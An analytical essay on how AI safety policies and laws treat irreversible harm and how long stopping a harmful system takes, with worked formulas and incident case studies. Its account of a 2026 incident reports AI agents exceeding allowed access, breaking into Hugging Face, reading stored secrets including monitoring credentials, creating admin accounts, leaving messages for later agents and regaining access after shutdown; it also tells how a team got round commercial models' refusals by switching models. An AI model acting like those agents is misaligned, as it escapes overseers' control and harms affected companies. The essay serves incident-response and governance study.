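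Once a category has passed the gate, OpenAI decides whether to deploy a particular model based on which threshold the model has reached and whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It does not apply the fifth criterion again, but time to stop can still matter. One argument OpenAI allows for the adequacy of safeguards is that monitors can catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, "within an acceptable time frame". The policy contains no figure for that time frame, but anyone who relied on the argument would have to estimate one.

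### The policies in late 2026

OpenAI has announced changes to its policy but has not said that the gate will change. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. That announcement does not mention the five criteria. The press took it as a full rewrite, as in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

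OpenAI meanwhile kept using its existing policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it gave Astra its first Critical rating under that policy. As of 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Astra was rated Critical because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The Critical threshold does not include how reversible the resulting attacks would be.

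OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet legal requirements. It covers a risk if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than in the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI decides under this framework whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers the scale and probability of the harm, with no separate test for irreversibility.

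This second document also covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after deployment may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. That makes sense only if someone can detect a manipulation campaign and stop it before it succeeds, an assumption OpenAI leaves unstated.

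Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026 together with Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), keeps the four criteria that determine which outcomes the company tests for but changes what the company does about a dangerous model. In 2025, Meta's rule for a model at the critical threshold was to stop development if the company could not reduce the risk. The 2026 rule, headed "Develop with Mitigations", lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. The same irreversible harm can therefore lead to different instructions under the two versions.

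One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes, large-scale fraud, does not clearly pass the gate. It includes "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a victim's trust over weeks or months before taking the money. The victim does not feel the harm at once, and banks sometimes recover the funds. Meta presumably treats the losses as irremediable because it expects AI to launder the money too fast for anyone to trace. If so, whether this outcome passes depends on how quickly banks and the police can act, as well as on what the model can do.

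Anthropic uses the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm in its safety arguments. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections for each level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, 3.4, has been in effect since July and has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

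Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately about "reversible threats" and "irreversible threats" from misaligned models that the company uses internally. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report concludes in both cases that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, but the distinction could still change which evidence matters. Staff who review a model's work a day later may be in time to undo a reversible act, but only a control that blocks the act beforehand can prevent an irreversible one. The report also describes Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring and its blocking measures separately.

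Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity", using Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. If responses are proportional to severity, two harms of the same size get the same response even if only one is reversible, unless the people rating severity have already taken reversibility into account.

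### Irreversibility in the law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems used for any of a list of high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list after weighing several factors, including how easily someone could correct or reverse what the system has done, given the technical means available. As written, this is a graded test of reversibility, which OpenAI's and Meta's safety policies lack.

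In practice, the factor can hardly distinguish one use from another. Article 7 also provides that outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk to one of these, so almost every candidate will count as hard to reverse. Another factor, whether a person can override a decision that might lead to harm, is closer to stoppability. It probably separates the candidates better, since a person can easily override a hiring recommendation but not a system that cuts off a gas supply in half a second.

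Article 14 also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them, for instance with a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. This duty concerns the source of a harm, so a provider could meet it in full and still have no way to deal with run-on, such as a rumour that keeps spreading after the system that started it is switched off.

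Irreversibility has a more definite effect in the Act's reporting rules. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but only up to 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

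Judging a disruption irreversible can shorten the reporting deadline by almost two weeks, but the provider has to make that judgement before it knows much. If an AI system damages a port's controls, engineers may not know on the second day whether they can repair them by the weekend or will need six months to replace them. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover a blackout that lasts three weeks and ends in a full repair, although the provider would still have to report any deaths the blackout caused.

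The EU's Code of Practice treats the speed of a harm and the difficulty of reversing it as separate factors, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine them. When signatories decide whether a risk is systemic, they consider how fast it could materialise, including whether it might outpace efforts to mitigate it. They also consider how hard the harm would be to reverse, on a range from changes that take extraordinary effort to repair to permanent ones. Both are contributing characteristics, which count towards treating a risk as systemic but are not required, so a slow harm can qualify if it is large and widespread enough.

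The Code names four risks that signatories must address regardless of these characteristics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion under its own criteria, but manipulation, a related risk, came back into its published policies because the company then signed the Code.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has no test for irreversibility. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, through certain kinds of conduct, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, which partly serves as a test of how quickly it happens. If a chatbot persuaded sixty people over a year, in separate conversations, to stop taking their heart medicine,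 a court might well count sixty incidents rather than one.

California's reporting rules don't use irreversibility either. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Imminence is probably a better trigger than irreversibility for those organising a response, because a developer can recognise imminent danger on the first day and a warning is most useful while harm can still be prevented.

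### Whether control can be regained

The two main definitions of loss of control also differ on irreversibility. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, but the Code of Practice's does not. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the Code's wording. Meta's definition is closer to the International AI Safety Report's, because it covers only cases in which humans lose control and "cannot feasibly regain" it.

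In September 2026, a shutdown failed at OpenAI, and a run continued for hours until someone stopped it by hand. An assessor could count this event under the Code's definition, because the shutdown had proved unreliable, but not under Meta's or the International AI Safety Report's, because a person regained control.

The wider definition includes near misses, so developers can learn from mistakes while they still do little harm. The narrower one reserves the term for the events that warrant the most alarm, but it is hard to apply during an event. Nobody can be sure that control is lost for good until people have tried to regain it, so an assessor using the narrower definition in the first hour has to predict how well the response will work.

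Meta partly avoids this difficulty by testing for earlier failures. Its two loss-of-control outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Meta doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might result, many of which it considers unforeseeable, but assumes that a system beyond control would "eventually" cause one. Because that harm wouldn't be instantaneous, these outcomes can meet Meta's fourth criterion only by being irremediable. Yet engineers can often restart a monitor that an AI system has disabled, so the outcomes Meta tests for are easier to reverse than the loss of control it defines. This is sensible in an early warning, but it means that Meta isn't applying the criterion very literally.

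### Slow but grave harms

The main objection to such a gate is that it excludes grave harms that develop slowly. Meta acknowledges that a catastrophic harm may fail the criteria because it unfolds gradually or because people can partly remedy it.

The objection doesn't apply to every slow harm, because the "or" means that a slow harm still qualifies if nobody can put it right, as with the dosing error. The harms that could be excluded are slow and at least partly remediable, and whether a harm belongs in that group can change over time. Suppose a country's water companies hand more and more of their work to AI systems and stop training engineers. In the third year, they can fix the problem by hiring and teaching people. By the fifteenth, the last engineers who could run the pumps without AI have retired, and an outage that once would have been a nuisance leaves cities without water for weeks.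 An assessor who looks at the problem in the third year would find a feasible remedy and exclude it, while one who takes the outcome to be full dependence in the fifteenth year would include it. Neither OpenAI nor Meta specifies which assessor is right.

Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework, is the real case people have argued over. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for dropping it unconvincing, granting that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but holding that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. thezvi also quoted the Critical threshold from the framework's first version, which described content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that persuasive might do severe harm in days. The claim that persuasion is too slow or too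 mild to track may therefore hold for today's influence campaigns but not for the capability OpenAI originally set out to track.

Defenders of the gate reply that other rules cover the harms the gate excludes. Meta handles them through separate safety and integrity processes, and OpenAI bans certain political uses and investigates influence operations. Defenders also argue that companies have limited attention. Meta said in 2025 that starting from a few catastrophic outcomes lets it concentrate on the most urgent risks rather than on many theoretical ones. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sorting risks by severity and scale lets organisations allocate resources in proportion, and points out that nuclear energy, finance and national security also reserve exceptional precautions for exceptional risks.

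The argument from limited attention is sound but incomplete. Testing for a single category of risk can take a team of specialists months, and a policy that tracked forty risks would probably track most of them badly. A slow harm also leaves time to respond, so a developer loses less by waiting, but only if somebody is watching for the harm and has the authority to act. A gradual harm can be hard to notice because each day looks little worse than the one before.

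The reply that other rules cover these harms is weaker. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits in advance to thresholds, tests before deployment and review by an internal Safety Advisory Group. A risk outside these commitments may still get plenty of work, but the policy sets no threshold at which OpenAI must act on it, and outsiders have less to hold the company to.

An easy partial remedy would be for OpenAI to add persuasion to its existing research list for risks it can't yet measure, without promising full tracking. The blogger reports that o3, an OpenAI model, recommended at least this step when asked to evaluate the company's argument.

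A "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" is another proposed remedy for the neglect of slow harms. A useful baseline needs a measurement taken now, repeated measurements later and an agreed level at which someone must respond. For the water companies, the measure could be the share of treatment plants that staff can run for a week without AI. A regulator might record 90% today and require new training if the figure fell below 70%, well before the dependence became irreversible. Deciding who should pay for the training is harder, because the dependence would come from the combined decisions of many water companies and several AI developers.

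## Timing a stop in a digital system

Developers rarely put a stopping time in their safety policies, so a rater usually has to estimate one. The estimate is easier for harms that occur on computers than for most others, because computers log events to the second and somebody often publishes the times after a bad incident. The rater needs to know how long each part of the stop takes and how much harm accumulates per minute meanwhile.

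### A sum and a multiplication

Suppose an online shop's AI agent starts paying out €40 a minute in refunds to customers who never returned anything. A bookkeeper notices after six hours. The manager takes 30 minutes to agree to switch the agent off, switching it off takes five minutes, and refunds already in the bank's queue keep leaving the account for two more hours.

time to stop = 360 + 30 + 5 + 120 = 515 minutes

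harm = 515 minutes × €40 a minute = €20,600

Because every minute costs the same, the shop has most to gain from shortening the longest interval. Halving the detection time would save €7,200, while halving the execution time would save €100. A daily spending alert is therefore probably worth buying for this shop, but a better off switch is not.

The rate often drops once someone has halted the source. If the queued refunds go out at only €10 a minute, the run-on costs €1,200 instead of €4,800 and the total falls to €17,000. The sum then needs two rates:

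harm = *r*₁ × (detection + decision + execution) + *r*₂ × run-on

Here *r*₁ is the rate while the source is active and *r*₂ is the average rate afterwards. (A harm that copies itself has no steady rate, and this sum can badly understate it.)

A rater working in advance has to guess some of the intervals and should give each guess as a range. If the bookkeeper might notice after two hours or only after 24, the refunds cost somewhere between €7,400 and €60,200. This eightfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about when the bookkeeper would notice, so the rater should try to narrow that interval next.

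### Knight Capital: 45 minutes with the switch in reach

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through a system it owned and could have switched off at any time. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and an obsolete program on that server kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. The system made over four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

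Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The actual rate varied because the loss came from shares Knight had never meant to buy or sell, and their prices moved throughout. At the average rate, Knight would have lost roughly $100 million if it had shut the system down after ten minutes, a severe loss but probably not enough to end the firm. After the actual loss, a competitor agreed to buy Knight before the end of the year.

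Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. They acted quickly but halted the wrong software. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the obsolete program on those servers too.

People in this position have to choose between diagnosing first and halting first. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *r* the harm per minute, *t* the minutes a diagnosis would take and *C* the cost of an unnecessary halt. Waiting costs *p* × *r* × *t* on average. Halting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, because a real fault would have required the halt anyway. It is better to halt first if

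*p* × *r* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose Knight's engineers expected to need 20 minutes, and an unnecessary halt would have cost $5 million in lost business and annoyed customers. With losses of $10 million a minute, halting first was the better choice if they thought the chance of a real fault was above 2.4%. Anyone who saw millions of unexplained trades would have put that chance far higher. The inequality assumes that the halt itself does no damage, which isn't always true. NIST's 2012 incident guidance describes a malicious program that contacts another machine at intervals and may wipe or encrypt the data if a responder cuts the connection.

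Knight also had warnings before the harm began. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally review them.

An automatic limit would have worked better than the emails. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares bought by mistake and $3.15 billion sold by mistake. At a steady pace, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have blocked orders within the first second.

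### Trading halts that nobody has to order

The US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 had already shown that people can be too slow. That afternoon, share indices that were down about 4% on the day fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start of the crash to an automated program selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The price of the futures fell 1.7% in the worst 15 seconds.

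At that speed, the price would have dropped another 7% in the minute a supervisor might have needed to notice the fall, check that it was real and order a halt. The futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover.

The pause covered only the futures. The disruption in individual shares lasted until about 3 p.m., and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from the shares' prices moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, so this part of the harm was hard to interrupt but easy to reverse. The United States also had a circuit breaker for the whole share market, a rule that halts all trading after a large enough fall, but that day's fall was too small to trigger it.

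Regulators then added more automatic halts. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system replaced this with a moving band of permitted prices. The market-wide circuit breaker now halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, does so again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. It halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic took hold.

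A circuit breaker removes most of the decision time because somebody made the decision months earlier, when there was no hurry. A false alarm does little harm, since it stops trading for only five or fifteen minutes, but halts can still cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered more than 1,200 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders then struggled to work out what those funds were worth.

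Circuit breakers also react only to what they measure. The first halts for individual shares had been in place for two years when Knight lost its money, but only sudden price moves triggered them, and a firm can go broke buying shares at fairly ordinary prices. An AI agent's misbehaviour is harder to detect, because no single number such as a price shows it. Some of its harms can be measured, though, so a company can cap what an agent spends in an hour, how many emails it sends or how many records it deletes, and suspend it automatically at the cap. A cap of €500 an hour on the shop's refunds would have stopped the agent in under 13 minutes.

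### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes, then days

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, so detection, decision and execution together took 78 minutes, which was reasonably fast for the middle of the night in the United States. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed.

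Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but did little for the others. Many crashed on every restart before they could download a fix, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. On 25 July, six days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that just over 97% of its Windows sensors were back online.

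Much of the time spent getting a computer system running again counts as time to stop the harm, not time to repair it. Each further hour that a hospital's booking system is down harms more patients, and restarting the system ends that. Rescheduling the operations that were already cancelled is repair, and has to be done separately.

The harm here is closer to a number of machines multiplied by the average time each was down. The two factors depend on different people:

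machine-hours lost = machines that crashed × average hours down

CrowdStrike controlled the first factor. If it had withdrawn the update after 20 minutes, far fewer machines would have downloaded it. Its customers controlled most of the second. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, while other large US airlines recovered sooner. Stopping times therefore varied widely between victims, even though the update and the 78 minutes were the same for all of them.

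CrowdStrike afterwards began sending such updates to small groups of machines first. This may not make a stop faster, but it slows the spread of harm. If a company sends a faulty update to 1% of its customers and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, a 78-minute response is nearly fast enough to protect the other 99%.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July 2026

In the three cases above, people or machines noticed the problem within minutes. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this and did not know about it for more than a week.

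Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed times. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the times of the first and last actions to the minute. The times of events inside OpenAI come from the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened (times in UTC) |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take their first action in the intrusion, at 02:28 |
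| 13 July | They take their last at 14:14, after Hugging Face's security team has cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the agents as its own |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

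The recognition came almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face already had, because the intruder had used them. Willison dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face about the breach to 16 July, the day of the disclosure. OpenAI dates it to 17 July and says it was then asking, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

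The Hugging Face incident lasted 107 hours and 46 minutes from the first action to the last. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events, and the later total was about 17,600 actions, or 163 an hour. Multiplying this rate by a number of hours gives a fair estimate of how much log there is to read, but the rate is a poor measure of harm because the damage came from a few actions that worked. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The agents also did most of their work on a single day.

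The measured time to stop also depends on when the harm began. In OpenAI's account, the agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Counting from then, the stop took about 58 hours instead of 108. Either start is valid, but a rater has to say which one the estimate uses.

The 11th was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has said the intruder spread through its internal systems over the weekend. The agents went from running code on one part of the system to full administrative control of several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's later improvements included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". That suggests detection or response had been slower than it would have been on a weekday, though the company hasn't published how the 108 hours divide between the two.

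### What a faster halt would have changed

OpenAI was the only party that could stop the agents at their source. It first moved to stop the runs 10 days and 15 hours after the agents' first action against Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July came about five and a half hours before that move, so halting the runs at the moment of the alert would have shortened the total time by 2%.

Even that 2% made no difference to Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out almost six days earlier. It mattered a good deal to OpenAI, because the agents were active inside its own infrastructure on 19 July. By 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. At 17:34 they finished their test exercise, and the responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

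OpenAI later adopted a 30-minute limit for clearing a critical alert and a 35-second target for halting agents through Control Room. If both had applied on 19 July, and the monitoring had treated the alert as critical, the agents would have stopped by about 12:34, two hours before they read the secrets. The same targets would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face, because no alert came during the intrusion to start the 30-minute limit.

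*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs over the preceding weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, 12 days before the agents' first action against Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking abilities, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

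It is hard to say whether those 12 days count as detection or decision. Somebody had already seen the activity and correctly identified its source, which suggests that detection was complete. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the agents were doing, and the staff who looked at the alert had an innocent-sounding explanation, since hacking is expected during a hacking test. For a rating, detection should end when someone with the authority to stop the harm understands that there is a harm. Otherwise an unread email would count as detection, and Knight would be rated as having detected its fault an hour and a half before it happened.

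The new 30-minute rule might have changed the outcome in June. The activity was real, so the responders could not have cleared the alert as a false alarm, and a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But the rule applies to alerts the monitoring system classes as critical, and a team used to odd behaviour in such tests might still have decided not to pause. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

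### How long nobody notices

Detection time is the hardest of the four intervals to estimate, because a rater has to predict how long people will fail to see something. A simple model helps where people or programs check at regular intervals. If checks come every *I* hours and each has a probability *q* of catching the harm, the average delay is

*I* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

A harm starts, on average, midway between two checks, so the average wait for the first check is half the interval. Suppose an insurance company's claims staff review their AI agent's decisions once a day, and at each check they have a one in four chance of spotting that the agent has begun rejecting valid claims. The problem then goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average. Checking twice a day with the same care cuts that to 1.75 days. Checking once a day but with a one in two chance of spotting the problem cuts it to 1.5 days.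 If staff always spotted the problem at the daily check, the average delay would be 12 hours, and only more frequent checks could shorten it.

In the model, each check has an independent chance of catching a fault, an assumption that is often too optimistic. A reviewer who missed a fault because they didn't know what to look for will probably miss it again at the next check. If the checks can't detect the fault at all, the delay lasts until an outsider complains.

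In real intrusions, detection lags well behind the attackers. CrowdStrike's "breakout time" is how long a criminal intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. It averaged 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. The security firm Mandiant found that intruders in its 2024 cases stayed in a network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. In 57% of those cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation.

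Both firms mainly see incidents that their own customers bring them, and well-defended organisations that stop an intruder in the first minute may never appear in Mandiant's median. But this can't explain the whole gap between half an hour and 11 days. CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and contain it within an hour. A team that exactly met this standard would now contain the intrusion about half an hour after the average criminal had moved to a second machine.

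AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-backed group using its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, but took ten days to work out the full extent of the operation. Hugging Face used AI both to flag the July intrusion and to read the attacker's log, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

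### Containing an AI agent

Guidance on containment has moved towards acting before people have finished investigating. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the basis for its 2025 incident guidance, gives several examples of how to contain an incident. Security software can do so automatically, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated part of the network. Responders can choose a measure themselves, or an outside party such as an internet provider can act for them. For a rater, these options differ mainly in decision time. An automatic measure takes seconds, while using an outside party may require a contract, a phone number and someone available to answer.

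AI agents make it less obvious what a responder has to isolate. The 2025 *AI Incident Response Framework* from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapts NIST's process to AI systems and covers attacks such as planting instructions in an agent's memory. Restarting an ordinary program from a clean copy usually removes whatever the attacker changed. But an agent with a planted instruction in its memory may restart from a clean copy of the model, read its memory and carry on as before. Responders therefore have to deal with the memory and anything else the agent has written, as well as the model.

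Stopping a digital system can take several steps and still not last, as OpenAI found in early July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents' activity overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services. Responders took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. The stop worked until the tests resumed on 7 July. By six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

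Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrative access. The earlier agents did not have to survive a shutdown, because later ones could continue their work. During OpenAI's cleanup in the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to leave one another messages. A rating that assumes a halt is final would not account for this, so a rater should also ask how long the halt is likely to last.

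Finding every running copy took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Six days later it found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. A quick halt depends on knowing where a model is running, which is presumably why OpenAI connected Control Room to every research job that generates model output. The company also designed the system to stop that output if Control Room itself fails. This guards against models running without a working off switch, but it causes some unnecessary halts. Such a design needs more care in machinery, where a sudden stop can injure someone.

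OpenAI recommends that organisations use several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. The need for this is clear from the secrets that the agents read on 19 July, which included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. The detection time in a rating means little if an intruder can switch off the tool that does the detecting.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's formal plan for AI safety incidents. Automated monitoring, an employee or a user can flag a problem, and a response team then assesses its cause, scope and impact and takes steps to contain it. In a fast incident, the team would do better to contain the problem before assessing it, because losses can grow as quickly as they did at Knight, which lost $10 million a minute.

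When Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's log, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The company recommends that others choose and test such a model before an incident, so that they don't lose time looking for one while an intruder is in their systems. It adds that using its own servers kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

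## When the source of harm copies itself

The online shop lost money to false refunds at a steady rate, so halving its response time would have halved the loss. Harm is no longer proportional to response time when the source copies itself, because each copy does harm and makes more copies. To stop the source, a responder has to stop every copy.

### Growth during the response

If the number of copies doubles every *d* minutes and a stop takes *T* minutes, the number grows during the response by a factor of

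2^(*T*/*d*)

until the copies run out of targets. With a doubling time of 10 minutes, a 60-minute response allows six doublings, so one copy becomes 64. A 30-minute response allows three, so one copy becomes 8. Only the ratio of *T* to *d* matters, which means that slowing the copying helps as much as speeding up the response. A cloud company that can't answer an alert in less than an hour could, for example, limit how many machines a new customer may start in that hour.

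Damage grows in much the same way. If each copy costs *h* a minute, the total cost by the time of the stop is

*h* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)

If each copy does €10 of damage a minute and the number of copies doubles every 10 minutes, a source that starts as one copy does about €9,100 of damage if it is stopped after 60 minutes and about €1,000 if it is stopped after 30. A source that never copied itself would have done €600 and €300.

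Both formulas overstate growth once most targets already have a copy. At a constant doubling time *d*, one copy reaches *K* targets after about *d* × log₂*K*. For 100,000 vulnerable machines and a 10-minute doubling time, that is 2 hours and 46 minutes. Responding after three hours limits that spread no more than responding after three days, although cleaning the machines sooner still reduces the damage.

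The responder also has to find every copy, since one missed copy can start the process again. If the chance of finding each copy is 99%, the chance of finding all 8 is 92%, but the chance of finding all 64 is 53%. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a company often misses several machines for the same reason, such as a branch office left off the list. With the same doubling time, a single remaining copy grows back to 64 within an hour if the cleaned machines are still vulnerable.

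### Slammer and the limits of human response

The best measurements come from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

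The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. At its initial rate, it would have grown from one copy to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down. Even if a team had detected Slammer and halted every copy within 60 seconds, the worm would already have grown more than a hundredfold. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) therefore calls the human response ineffective.

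Slammer was much easier to remove than to interrupt. It lived only in a machine's working memory, so an administrator could remove it by restarting the machine, but then had to install a patch before another copy arrived. Microsoft had published the patch six months before the outbreak. The worm carried no destructive program, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

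In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how fast responders would have to act to contain Code-Red, a slower worm that had infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. To keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines, responders would have to either block each infected machine's address within about 20 minutes or start filtering out all traffic containing the worm's code within about two hours of the outbreak.

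Responders had 20 minutes to block an infected machine's address because that is how long the machine took, on average, to infect another. Each infected machine in the simulation tried 10 addresses a second, or 12,000 in 20 minutes, and about one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If machines stayed active for longer, each would infect more than one other on average, and the outbreak would grow. The filter allowed more time because a single description of the worm's code worked against every copy, including those responders hadn't found yet. A faster worm would shorten both limits in proportion. If it tried addresses 100 times as quickly, responders would have about 12 seconds to block each address and just over a minute to install the filter.

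Those times assume that the measures work everywhere. When Moore and colleagues simulated partial coverage, they found that the filters had to cover nearly all the paths between machines. The simulated Code-Red worm doubled about every 14 minutes. If filters blocked 90% of its attempts to spread, it would double about every 140 minutes and could still grow more than a thousandfold in a day.

### WannaCry's kill switch and Conficker's survivors

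WannaCry, which spread on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It infected hundreds of thousands of machines within days and disrupted hospitals across England. Before doing anything on a new machine, it tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and shut down if it got a response. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the name and registered it for about $11, intending only to track the infections. New copies then went dormant almost everywhere.

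Registering the domain was a very cheap way to stop WannaCry, but it left much unfixed. It did not decrypt any files. Machines that couldn't reach the domain, for instance because a company network blocked it, had no protection, and versions that didn't check for the domain appeared within days. Most importantly, the machines still had the flaw that WannaCry had used to get in. Another worm, NotPetya, used the same flaw about six weeks later and did more than $10 billion of damage. In August 2018, 15 months after Hutchins registered the domain, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

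Conficker, a worm that lasted longer still, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Every day, each infected machine checked a new list of domain names for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers registered those names before the worm's operators could. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, but the coalition still largely cut them off from the infected machines. They eventually abandoned the worm.

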